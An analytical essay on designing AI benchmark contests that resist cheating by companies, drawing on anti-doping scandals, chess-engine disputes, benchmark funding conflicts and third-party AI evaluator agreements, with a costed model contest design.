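A random drug test can catch doping only in the few days when the substance is detectable. An organiser who suspects a company of substituting a stronger model for the contest has an easier job, because the company serves its ordinary model the rest of the year. The organiser can test that model on any of those days and compare its score with the contest result.

Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 contest problems. A few weeks later, the organiser buys access through ordinary customer accounts and gives the public version 500 new problems of the same difficulty. If it scores 70%, the gap is 3.7 standard errors, too large to blame on luck. The organiser should run this audit while the company must still keep the tested version available, as Arena's rules require for 30 days, so that the company can't explain the drop as an update. The organiser also shouldn't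 announce the date, because the company could then bring the stronger model back for the audit.

Audits of this kind don't identify contamination. A model that memorised leaked problems before the contest will still have them memorised afterwards, and it could fail the new problems for the same reason as a substituted model. The organiser would know something was wrong but would need the escrowed evidence to find out what.

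### Protecting and paying insiders

Cheating in a company often takes several people. At Baidu, junior engineers made the extra submissions on a team leader's orders. If 20 employees know about a leak and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. If each has a 5% chance, it is 64%. These figures are too high because colleagues influence one another, but few statistical tests for contamination could be as likely to catch a careful cheat.

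Employees have good reasons to keep quiet, including confidentiality agreements, company shares and fear of losing their jobs. The entry contract could state that no confidentiality agreement prevents staff from reporting to the organiser, and that retaliation counts as a violation. The organiser could also pay rewards from a deposit that every entrant makes. Rewards will attract some false reports, so the organiser should pay only after independent evidence confirms the accusation, and keep the company's name confidential until then.

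### Why training records are weaker than urine

An official watches an athlete provide a urine sample, but nobody outside an AI company watches its training runs, and they leave no physical sample to collect. The company writes the logs itself and can leave out an incriminating file before computing any hashes.

A model's weights are the closest equivalent to an athlete's sample, because training on leaked problems changes them. But they contain nothing as distinctive as a banned steroid, and later methods may not detect signs of cheating that further training has hidden.

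An auditor could check the records by repeating part of the training. The auditor would start from one saved copy of the weights, train on the listed files, and see whether the result matched the next saved copy. Suppose the company saved 1,000 copies and used leaked problems in ten of the intervals between them. Repeating 50 randomly chosen intervals would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. For a model that cost $200 million to train, this would cost about $10 million, which no contest could afford. If an insider named the right interval, repeating only that one would cost about $200,000. But computers rarely reproduce a training run exactly, so the auditor would have to tolerate small differences, and the effect of a small leak might be too small to distinguish from them.

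AI organisers also have too few entrants to learn much from their own results. WADA's laboratories analyse almost 300,000 samples a year. Suppose an AI contest has 12 entrants, each with a 20% chance of cheating, and the checks catch half of those who cheat. The organiser would catch nobody 28% of the time, and then couldn't tell whether anyone had cheated. It can measure its detection rate better by training small models on leaked problems and mixing them with clean ones, without telling the reviewers which are which. With only 12 entrants, though, it can audit all of them.

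## Keeping the organiser independent

An organiser can seal its problems, run every entry offline and store the evidence for ten years, but still choose not to examine it. Someone may have paid it not to look, or it may fear what it would find. Governance capture means that entrants control or influence the body that is supposed to police them.

Money is the most obvious threat to an organiser's independence, but there are others. Staff move between the organiser and the entrants, or hope to. Entrants may nominate jury members, as the AI olympiad in Astana allowed. A contest may depend on one famous entrant for its audience, and a government may want its own country to win. Even an organiser with none of these ties has a reason to keep quiet about cheating, because a scandal would hurt its contest.

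### Athletics under Lamine Diack

Lamine Diack was president of the world athletics federation, then called the IAAF, from 1999 to 2015. In 2020 a Paris court convicted him of corruption. Tests had found suspicious blood profiles in Russian athletes, who paid about €3.5 million to have the officials who received the results delay or bury their cases. This let some of the athletes compete at the 2012 Olympics. The court sentenced Diack to four years in prison, two of them suspended, and also convicted the former head of the federation's anti-doping department.

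Diack denied corruption, and died in 2021 before a court could hear his appeal. But he told the trial that he had slowed the Russian cases down to protect a sponsorship deal with a Russian state bank, which he seems to have thought of as a defence. Delaying cases for that reason is close to what Buechel and colleagues' model predicts of an organiser whose sponsors leave when it catches someone cheating.

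A star can have a similar effect without any bribes. The international cycling union took donations totalling $125,000 from Lance Armstrong, and an independent commission concluded in 2015 that the union's officials had given him preferential treatment. The commission found no proof that the donations had paid for the cover-up of a positive test, and the union said it had spent the money on fighting doping. Both may be true, because officials who needed a champion to attract viewers had a reason to favour him even without the money.

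In 2017 the international athletics federation handed its anti-doping work to the Athletics Integrity Unit (AIU), which has its own board and staff but is still funded by the federation. Three years later the AIU brought a case over missed tests against Christian Coleman, the reigning world champion at 100 metres, and the resulting ban kept him out of the Tokyo Olympics. The case is some evidence of the AIU's independence, though not proof, because a federation protecting its stars would probably not have pursued him.

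### The Moscow laboratory

In Russia, the anti-doping laboratory itself took part in the cheating. When a Russian athlete tested positive, the Moscow laboratory told the sports ministry, and a deputy minister decided whether the laboratory should report the result or record it as negative. Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run the laboratory, described the system to the New York Times in 2016 after moving to the United States. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor whom the World Anti-Doping Agency hired to investigate, confirmed the main points.

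That was harder at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, where foreign experts worked in the laboratory, so the security service found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof bottles. At night, staff passed samples out through a hole in the wall and replaced the urine with clean urine the athletes had provided months earlier. McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 athletes had been involved in or benefited from the wider scheme. The Russian government admitted failings but denied that it had run a doping programme, and blamed Rodchenkov.

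In 2019 Russia gave the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) the database of its anti-doping laboratory, which WADA had demanded as a condition of lifting earlier sanctions. WADA could tell that someone had deleted and altered records because a whistleblower had already given it an older copy. If the organiser of an AI competition leaves traces and training logs with the entrant, or with anyone who wants the entrant to win, it will have no older copy to compare them with.

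### The 23 Chinese swimmers

At a meet in Shijiazhuang that began on 31 December 2020, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. China's anti-doping agency decided that the drug had got into their food in a hotel kitchen. It didn't suspend anyone or announce the cases, and several of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics in 2021. The World Anti-Doping Agency reviewed the file and chose not to appeal. The public learned of the cases only in April 2024, from the New York Times and the German broadcaster ARD.

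WADA said it had no evidence against the contamination theory and that outside lawyers had advised against an appeal. The amounts were tiny, the swimmers had stayed in the same hotel, and some had tested both positive and negative within a short time, which would be a strange pattern for deliberate doping. But nobody has explained how a heart drug got into the kitchen, and the evidence that it was there came from China's security ministry. WADA asked Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor, to review its conduct. He found no bias towards China and called the decision not to appeal reasonable. Critics, led by the US anti-doping agency (USADA), replied that WADA had chosen its own reviewer.

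The United States then stopped paying its dues. Carveth (2026), in *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*, reports that the unpaid amount has reached $11.4 million and that WADA's risk committee now considers the agency's finances its biggest risk. WADA's budget is still growing, to $56.3 million in 2027, but Russia hasn't paid either, and the unpaid dues are leaving less money for research (Mile A Minute, *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million*, 2026).

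If the US debt covers three years, it comes to about $3.8 million a year, or 7% of the 2027 budget. Withholding even this small share has caused a lot of trouble. American officials say they are holding WADA to account for being too soft on China, and they may be right to. But a government could also withhold money because WADA was too hard on its own athletes.

WADA has meanwhile moved to keep host countries away from sensitive decisions. From January 2027 a host's anti-doping agency may not help plan the tests at an Olympics or choose whom to test, according to *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026). A working group wants the same rule at other major events, with an independent body also handling the results, while the host keeps logistics, education and contact with the police. Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events*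 (2026) quotes WADA's president, Witold Banka, as saying that this would protect events from allegations of bias "whether justified or not". (Both reports come from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which is hardly neutral here.)

*WADA Discusses Need for Independent Testing at Major Events* (Frodyma, 2026) reports that USADA disagreed with the plan. The next Summer Olympics are in Los Angeles, so USADA will be one of the first agencies to lose the work. Even if WADA was glad to pass the rule, it is a good one, because a host country's agency may test fairly but visiting athletes have no way to know that.

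### Rybka and the panel of rivals

Organisers can also lose credibility by being too close to an entrant's competitors. Rybka, a chess program by Vasik Rajlich, won the World Computer Chess Championship every year from 2007 to 2010. The rules required original work and required entrants to name anyone whose code they had used. In 2011 a group of rival programmers complained that Rybka derived from two other programs, Crafty and Fruit, the latter of which had public code. The organiser, the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), set up a panel of chess programmers, some of whom had written competing engines. The ICGA then took away Rajlich's titles and banned him for life.

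The panel didn't have Rybka's source code, so its members worked backwards from the finished program. They found that the early versions judged positions by features that matched Fruit's much more closely than independent programs usually match each other. Rajlich had said openly that he had studied Fruit and taken many things from it, but he denied copying game-playing code. Søren Riis, a computer scientist who defended him, argued that the panel had mistaken shared ideas for shared code. Programmers routinely borrow ideas, and the rule didn't define how much borrowing made a program unoriginal.

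Rajlich took little part in the ICGA's investigation, which weakens his complaint about it. But he complained to FIDE, and in 2015 its Ethics Commission faulted the lifetime ban and gave the ICGA a warning. The commission did not resolve the question of copying.

The ICGA may well have been right about the code, but it let people who had lost to Rybka help decide the case, and it imposed a penalty that its rules didn't clearly provide for. Rajlich's supporters could therefore argue about those decisions instead of the code. Rivals make excellent investigators, as MLPerf shows, but somebody else should judge their evidence.

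### Who pays for AI benchmarks

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The same day, the organiser, Epoch AI, disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had the problems and solutions, except for about 50 of the 300, which were held in reserve. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's funding or access.

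Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and that it should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke that promise. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. This was lower than OpenAI's December result, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the released model was different, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems.

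The reserve is a sensible safeguard but a weak one. If a model's true score is about 25%, the standard error of the difference between 250 exposed problems and 50 reserved ones is

√(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.25 × 0.75/50) = 6.7 percentage points.

Training on the exposed problems would have to raise the score on them by about 13 points before the gap reached two standard errors, so a company could gain ten points without anyone being able to show it.

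Arena has a different problem, because its customers are its entrants. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. Investors put in $100 million that year and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. One investor, Andreessen Horowitz, also holds shares in OpenAI. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to AI developers, who can take their business elsewhere if they dislike a ranking. It also needs OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on its public leaderboard, since few people would visit a ranking without them.

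Arena's founders have promised that the leaderboard will never favour any provider. They can reasonably point out that visitors' votes decide the ratings, but this doesn't show that the rules around the votes, such as how many private variants a company may test, are impartial. Arena could make its promise more credible by publishing how much of its revenue comes from each entrant.

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs leaderboards that rank Meta's models against their competitors. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work while keeping a seat on Scale's board. Scale said that it remained independent and wouldn't give Meta its other customers' confidential data, but some large customers, including Google, reportedly moved to leave anyway. Nobody has shown that Scale altered a score. However,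 Scale also holds the hidden test problems, and Meta could gain an unfair advantage without any change to the scores if somebody showed it those problems.

### What the evaluator agreements allow

An organiser that inspects a company's weights or training records will have to agree with the company on what it may publish. AI companies negotiated several such agreements in the autumn of 2026, for safety assessments rather than contests.

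Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR started from a weak position because the companies taking part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved which non-public information it could disclose. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk staff. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions in certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

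METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. This was a broader power than the October announcement suggested, perhaps because the work began in August. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

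That right matters because a reader who knows that most of the evidence is missing can trust the conclusion less, whereas a silent redaction would have left the report looking complete. METR also used its freedom to disagree in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

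Two months earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. The November review shows that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, at least politely. It doesn't answer the point about revocation, because a company that can end an evaluator's access has influence over the evaluator even if the evaluator never mentions it.

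OpenAI signed up four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on disputes, conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers Transluce's computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report and can hear disputes.

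*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which rule out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

| Agreement | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, November report | Any non-public information | That redactions took place, and whether findings depended on them |
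| METR at Anthropic, October terms | Material in set categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Its findings, which Anthropic can't veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions or refused confirmations affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

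None of these is a veto over a whole report, but Transluce's ban on discussing internal models comes close to a veto on that subject. A company that controls access can also limit the findings before anyone writes them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who complained that the assessors had narrow scopes and couldn't read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. By 4 December Apollo was reporting limits on its access, and Nightingale's researchers warned that it might be unable to reach a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

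Goodfire's possible conflict of interest involves money it could receive in the future. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work, since its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. That is fine for research, but a contest shouldn't use a judge that an entrant might buy.

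A contest organiser can get better terms than these, because it needs to publish less. A score, an assurance tier and a statement that an entrant broke rule 3 reveal nothing about how to build a model. The entry contract can let companies redact technical secrets but not those three things. It should also name an outsider to settle disputes over what counts as a secret.

### Dividing the work and hearing appeals

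Separation means that different bodies write the problems, run the entries and judge the results. Suppose each body has a 5% chance of being corrupt. If one body did all three jobs, the chance of a rigged result would be 5%. If each body keeps records that would expose the others, rigging takes at least two of them, and the chance falls to 0.7%. But a leak takes only one corrupt body, so if all three can read the problems beforehand, the chance of a leak rises to 14%. The body running the entries should therefore receive the problems encrypted, and the judges shouldn't see them until the run is over.

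Recusal, in which a judge with a conflict of interest steps aside, is easier to arrange but relies on judges disclosing their conflicts. In a field this small it can also leave too few judges, because the people best able to judge a frontier model have often worked for one of the companies or may want to. First Proof's temporary ban on AI work for its problem-writers avoids some of these conflicts. An organiser can also recruit mathematicians and statisticians who have never wanted a job in AI, although it may have to explain more to them.

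Appeals protect entrants from an unfair organiser, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport has a long record of hearing them. In 2018 it overturned the Sochi doping sanctions on 28 Russian athletes because there was not enough evidence against them as individuals. In 2020 it halved the four-year ban that WADA had imposed on Russia over the altered database. Many people thought both decisions too lenient, and some of the 28 had probably doped, but an appeal court is worth funding only if it sometimes overrules the authorities.

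The Chinese case shows a gap in this system. WADA and the swimming federation could have appealed, but both decided not to. The swimmers who finished behind the Chinese team couldn't challenge the decision because nobody had told them about it. The organiser of an AI competition should let entrants appeal their own punishments and let rivals appeal when it clears an entrant. To make that possible, it has to publish every decision with reasons, including those that find nothing wrong, though it can leave out the names of entrants it has cleared.

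### Finding money that doesn't decide the result

All of this costs money, and some funders will pay because they need accurate results. The US government pays for NIST's face recognition tests because its agencies buy the software. Donors can also give large sums, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It took no payment from Anthropic for its November report, although it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Some funders also have an interest in the result. Konwinski, who funded the K Prize, co-founded the AI company Perplexity, and a donor whose fortune is in AI shares isn't neutral either. Evaluators should therefore publish who their donors are and what those donors own. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could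 support evaluators, in a proposal that will also cover funding.

Companies with an interest in the result can also safely pay for the judging if they can't choose the judge. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire and pay their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment on 473 plants. For half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the pooled payment contributed.

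An AI contest that costs $1.2 million a year could charge each of 12 entrants $100,000 in advance, whatever their results. If one entrant left in anger, the organiser would lose 8% of its income, whereas a contest with a single sponsor would lose all of it if that sponsor left. Hiding the payers' names from the organiser would add little, because there are so few possible payers and any of them could tell the organiser that it had paid. A reserve would help more, because even a small loss can be hard to replace. WADA is struggling to replace about 7% of its budget. An organiser with a year's costs in the bank could disqualify any of the 12 entrants and still hold the next contest.

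## A worked contest design

Even an independent organiser has to decide which checks to use and in what order. Three published proposals are a good place to start. All three would test models on problems nobody has seen, but they differ in which parties they guard against.

### Three proposals

Cruz and Aji mainly distrust the entrants, though they also expect the organiser to make mistakes. Their LLM Olympiad would take frozen entries, run them all through one harness and release everything afterwards. It would keep even the task types secret so that a company couldn't train for, say, extracting facts from reports. The threats they list range from problems leaking while they are being written to readers misunderstanding a single average score. They would ask a closed model a few questions twice to detect whether it had changed during the contest. This check is weak because an unchanged model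 often varies its answers, and a substitute may give the same ones.

They admit that nothing in their design can detect hidden help behind an API, and that a contest with few tasks may reward whichever skills the committee happened to pick. Their suggested pilot has 5 to 10 tasks with 100 to 500 questions each, but having many questions per task doesn't solve the second problem. If one model's lead over another varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, its average lead over ten tasks has a standard error of about 3 points, however many questions each task contains. Nobody seems to have run an LLM Olympiad yet.

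Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, also try to guard against collusion between test writers and a model's developer. Their platform, PeerBench, spreads the work over many contributors, who write secret tests, and reviewers, who rate the tests. Both groups would forfeit a deposit if they misbehaved. The platform continually retires old tests and publishes them. A prototype is online, but the paper reports no results from it.

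The reputation system looks easy to game. Reviewers give each test a rating from −1 to 2, and gain reputation when their ratings match the consensus. They can also see one another's ratings, so the safest strategy is to copy. A test's weight in the final score is

max(0, 0.7*q* + 0.3 × min(2, *ρ*/100)),

where *q* is its average rating and *ρ* is the contributor's reputation. A contributor with a reputation of 200 would get a weight of 0.25 for a test that reviewers rated −0.5. Reputation is mostly the sum of past ratings, so a patient contributor could earn it with 200 decent tests and then favour a friend's model.

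Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty, which they call temporal fairness. Models tested on different dates get either the same questions, which may have leaked, or different ones, so their scores are hard to compare. Testing every model at once and then discarding the questions would be fairest, but the prototype prioritizes immediate scores because developers want quick feedback. It also queries models on their developers' servers, although the paper's principles call for a sealed environment. Two of the paper's contributors work at Forest AI, whose *AI Validation Infrastructure* lists PeerBench among the company's products, so they may have an interest in its adoption.

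Sculley and colleagues worry most about leaks, including accidental ones, and argue that contest platforms already know how to prevent many of them. Unlike the other two proposals, theirs has been put into practice many times. In the CAFA 5 contest of 2023, for example, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before anyone had determined them, and the organisers scored the predictions months later. Sculley and colleagues accept that nobody can fairly repeat such a test once it is public. Their experience is mostly with contests in which entrants submit code or predictions. For closed models, they suggest that companies agree not to collect or train on test data, but such an agreement doesn't verify that the companies comply.

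### The nearest trials

First Proof's second batch came closest to an LLM Olympiad. Abouzaid and colleagues started a fresh cloud server for each system, loaded the ten problems and collected the answers within 24 hours. The testers knew the systems only as A, B, C and D, according to Harvard FAS. The 30 referees saw the answers under animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Model use cost between $117 and $4,799 per system, and the servers cost less than $35 in total. But the organisers controlled only the software that called the models, while the models themselves ran on the companies' own computers.

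The trial also showed why a contest needs a published rule on retries. ProofCouncil had no answer to problem 6 because of a technical fault, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to it came from a separate retry. There may have been good reasons for both, but a losing entrant would want to see the rule.

A second trial tested a closed model without exposing the weights or the questions. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe how Google placed a small Gemini model in protected hardware, where outside evaluators tested it on unpublished questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and mentions a 2024 rehearsal that used only public material. The hardware was in Google's own cloud, but a contest should use a data centre that the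 entrant doesn't control.

### One year of the contest

Suppose 20 companies each enter one system. Eight submit open weights, four run closed models on attested hardware, and eight offer only an API. The numbers of companies and problems are assumptions, as are any costs given without a source.

1. January: The organiser publishes the rules and calls for mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Authors promise not to work for AI companies until the results are out. The organiser collects 3,000 candidates and expects to keep half. (Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, recalls about 20 questions behind the scenes of First Proof's ten-problem batch, though some of the others went to a separate public exercise.)

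2. February to April: The organiser screens the problems with several companies' models and has specialists attack the scoring software. It then picks 1,000 problems at random for the contest and gives the other 500 to a separate body as a reserve. It publishes a hash of each set.

3. 1 May: Entries close. Each company declares its owners, registers its exact system and reports how it searched its training data for overlaps. It also places training records and, where it agrees to, encrypted weights in escrow.

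4. Mid-May: All 20 systems take the test during the same 48 hours, each with at most $10,000 of computing. Nobody sees a score.

5. Late May: On an unannounced date, the organiser gives every system the 500 reserve problems. It tests the API models through ordinary customer accounts.

6. June: Reviewers read the traces of successful runs. The organiser shows the contest problems to all the companies, which have two weeks to challenge any that are faulty. Outside judges decide the challenges, and the organiser rescores everyone after each correction.

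7. July: The organiser publishes every score with its cost and assurance tier, along with the problems and the scoring code. Each tier has its own winner, and a gap within the margin of error counts as a tie.

8. The following July: The organiser publishes the full traces, the reasons for its decisions and the share of planted cheats that its reviewers caught. It also runs any new contamination tests on the stored weights. By then most companies will have replaced the models, so they have less reason to keep the traces secret.

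The challenge period matters because even famous tests contain many mistakes. Stanford HAI cites a review that found the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% in one mathematics test to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Cruz and Aji describe two models that made the same number of errors on the original GSM8K, but on a corrected version, one made eight times as many as the other.

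The reserve is the most useful check in this design. Because the organiser divided the problems at random, an honest system should do about equally well on both sets. Leaked contest problems, human help and a secretly stronger model would all raise the contest score without raising the reserve score. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.16/1,000 + 0.16/500) = 2.2 percentage points.

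If the organiser investigates every gap above two standard errors, it will notice a cheat worth ten points almost every time, one worth four points 43% of the time and one worth two points only 14% of the time. It also has a 37% chance of flagging at least one of 20 honest companies.

### What each check leaves open

| Route | Main check | What remains possible | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the problems early | New problems, with the reserve held separately | A leak of both sets, or one worth only a few points | $600,000 |
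| Trying too often | One entry per group of companies and no early scores | Entering through a company with hidden owners | $20,000 |
| Choosing what to report | No withdrawals, and every score published | Private runs once the problems are public | $10,000 |
| Human help during the run | Isolated or attested runs for 12 entries | Small amounts of help behind the other eight APIs | $180,000 |
| Running a different or larger system | Reserve test on an unannounced date | A small boost, or recognising the organiser's accounts | $100,000 |
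| Exploiting the scorer | Separate scorer, advance audit and trace review | A flaw that everyone misses | $90,000 |
| Influence over the organiser | Equal fees paid in advance, and outside judges | Friendships and hopes of a job | $150,000 |

The first row is based on $200 per candidate problem. The computing figures are based on $10 per problem, close to the $12 that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost in First Proof's second batch, plus $5,000 for each isolated run. The seven rows add up to $1.15 million. Adding $750,000 for five staff, $80,000 for the API runs and up to $20,000 for two years of storage brings the total to $2 million, or $100,000 per company.

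The spending cap keeps the contest fair but would hide the strengths of a product that relies on intensive search. The most expensive system in First Proof's second batch, from the University of California, Los Angeles, cost $480 a problem and at that rate would cost $480,000 to run in this contest.

### The weakest route

It is tempting to add up the checks and conclude that the contest is well protected. Suppose three independent checks catch 10%, 15% and 20% of cheats. If every cheat has to pass all three, together they catch

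1 − 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 39%.

This is well above the 20% needed to deter the company in the earlier example, which had $20 million to gain and $80 million to lose. Cheating would cost it $19 million on average.

But suppose each check covers a different route: one detects leaked problems, another human help and the third a substituted model. The company needs only one route and will take the one with the 10% check. It has a 90% chance of gaining $20 million and a 10% chance of losing $80 million, so on average it gains $10 million. The organiser could improve the best check from 20% to 60% without changing that average gain.

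Even when all three checks cover the same cheat, they may not be independent, because a careful company is more likely to evade every one of them. In the worst case, the two weaker checks catch only companies that the best one also catches, and the combined detection rate is 20%, the break-even point.

The weakest check also depends on how much each cheating route is worth. A route worth $5 million, with the same $80 million to lose, needs a detection rate of only 6%, so a 10% check is enough. The organiser should therefore spend its next dollar on the check whose detection rate is furthest below the rate needed for its route.

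In this contest, that is probably a small amount of help behind an API. The reserve test flags a two-point cheat only 14% of the time, and some inquiries will prove nothing. That won't deter the company if two points decide first place and first place is worth $20 million. The organiser could enlarge the reserve, but even 5,000 problems would flag a two-point cheat only about a third of the time, and the company could more easily spot so many customer queries. It is cheaper to declare a tie in the API tier whenever the gap is below about five points. This reduces what a small cheat can earn, although a company could still cheat its way into the tie.

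### Two cheaper versions

An academic contest can require teams to hand over their systems. At a 2026 contest hosted by IJCAI, an AI conference, the organisers ran submitted models in containers on ordinary processors. Prizes can also be small, as in *From Noise to Knowledge*, a 2025 contest at the NeurIPS conference that offered a total of $12,000 for its top three places. If volunteers write the problems, the organiser might need $40,000 for a part-time coordinator and $8,000 for computing, which comes to $60,000 with prizes of that size. The winner gains much less than a company would, so weaker checks may be enough.

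A standing leaderboard needs tests more than once a year. Its organizers could give all the models 100 new problems at the same time each quarter and then publish the problems, which would avoid most of PeerBench's difficulty with dates. At the same prices, the annual cost would be $240,000 for problems and computing for 20 models, plus $300,000 for two staff.

The last row of this table assumes that exactly one of the two systems solves 10% of the problems.

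| | Full contest | Academic contest | Standing leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed cost per year | $2 million | $60,000 | $540,000 |
| Claim it can support | Which system did best within each tier, with a check on sudden changes | What a known program could do on a known computer | How well a company's service answered new questions that quarter |
| Claim it can't support | That API companies gave no help worth a few points | That the winner beats leading closed models | Which model answered, or how |
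| Gap equal to two standard errors | 2 points | 4.5 points | 6.3 points in a quarter, 3.2 over a year |

### Companies that announce their own scores

Companies can stay out of the contest, test themselves and announce the results, and stricter rules give them more reason to do so. First Proof's second batch admitted only publicly available models. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that this excluded Google's specialised mathematics system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI was the only large company to take part. Castelvecchi expected the absent companies to try the published problems informally.

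The public doesn't always see the difference. Gizmodo's headline, *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad*, treats the two companies alike, and only the article itself explains that OpenAI hadn't officially entered.

Still, the objection is stronger against rules about who may enter than against rules about how the organiser tests entrants. An unreleased model can take a sealed or attested test without loss of rigour, as long as its score carries a warning that customers can't buy it yet. Companies that refuse both kinds of test can use the API tier, and can enter under a code name until the results come out. Anthropic joined OpenAI in First Proof's third batch, so a strict contest can attract more large companies as it becomes established.

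The organiser can also publish the list of companies it invited. If buyers assume that absent companies would have done badly, the strongest company gains by entering. The second strongest then looks worse for staying away, and so does each weaker company in turn. This works only if buyers notice who is absent and entering costs little compared with what a sale brings in. A large customer could help by asking for an official score in its contracts, much as government buyers make NIST's face recognition tests worth entering.

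In the first years, many companies may still refuse to enter. About $1.6 million of the $2 million is fixed, so if only eight companies entered, each would pay $220,000. Raising the fee would drive more companies away, and dropping the reserve test to please them would remove the main check on the API tier. A new organiser should therefore find donors for the fixed costs before inviting anyone, and charge the companies about $20,000 each for their own runs and checks.
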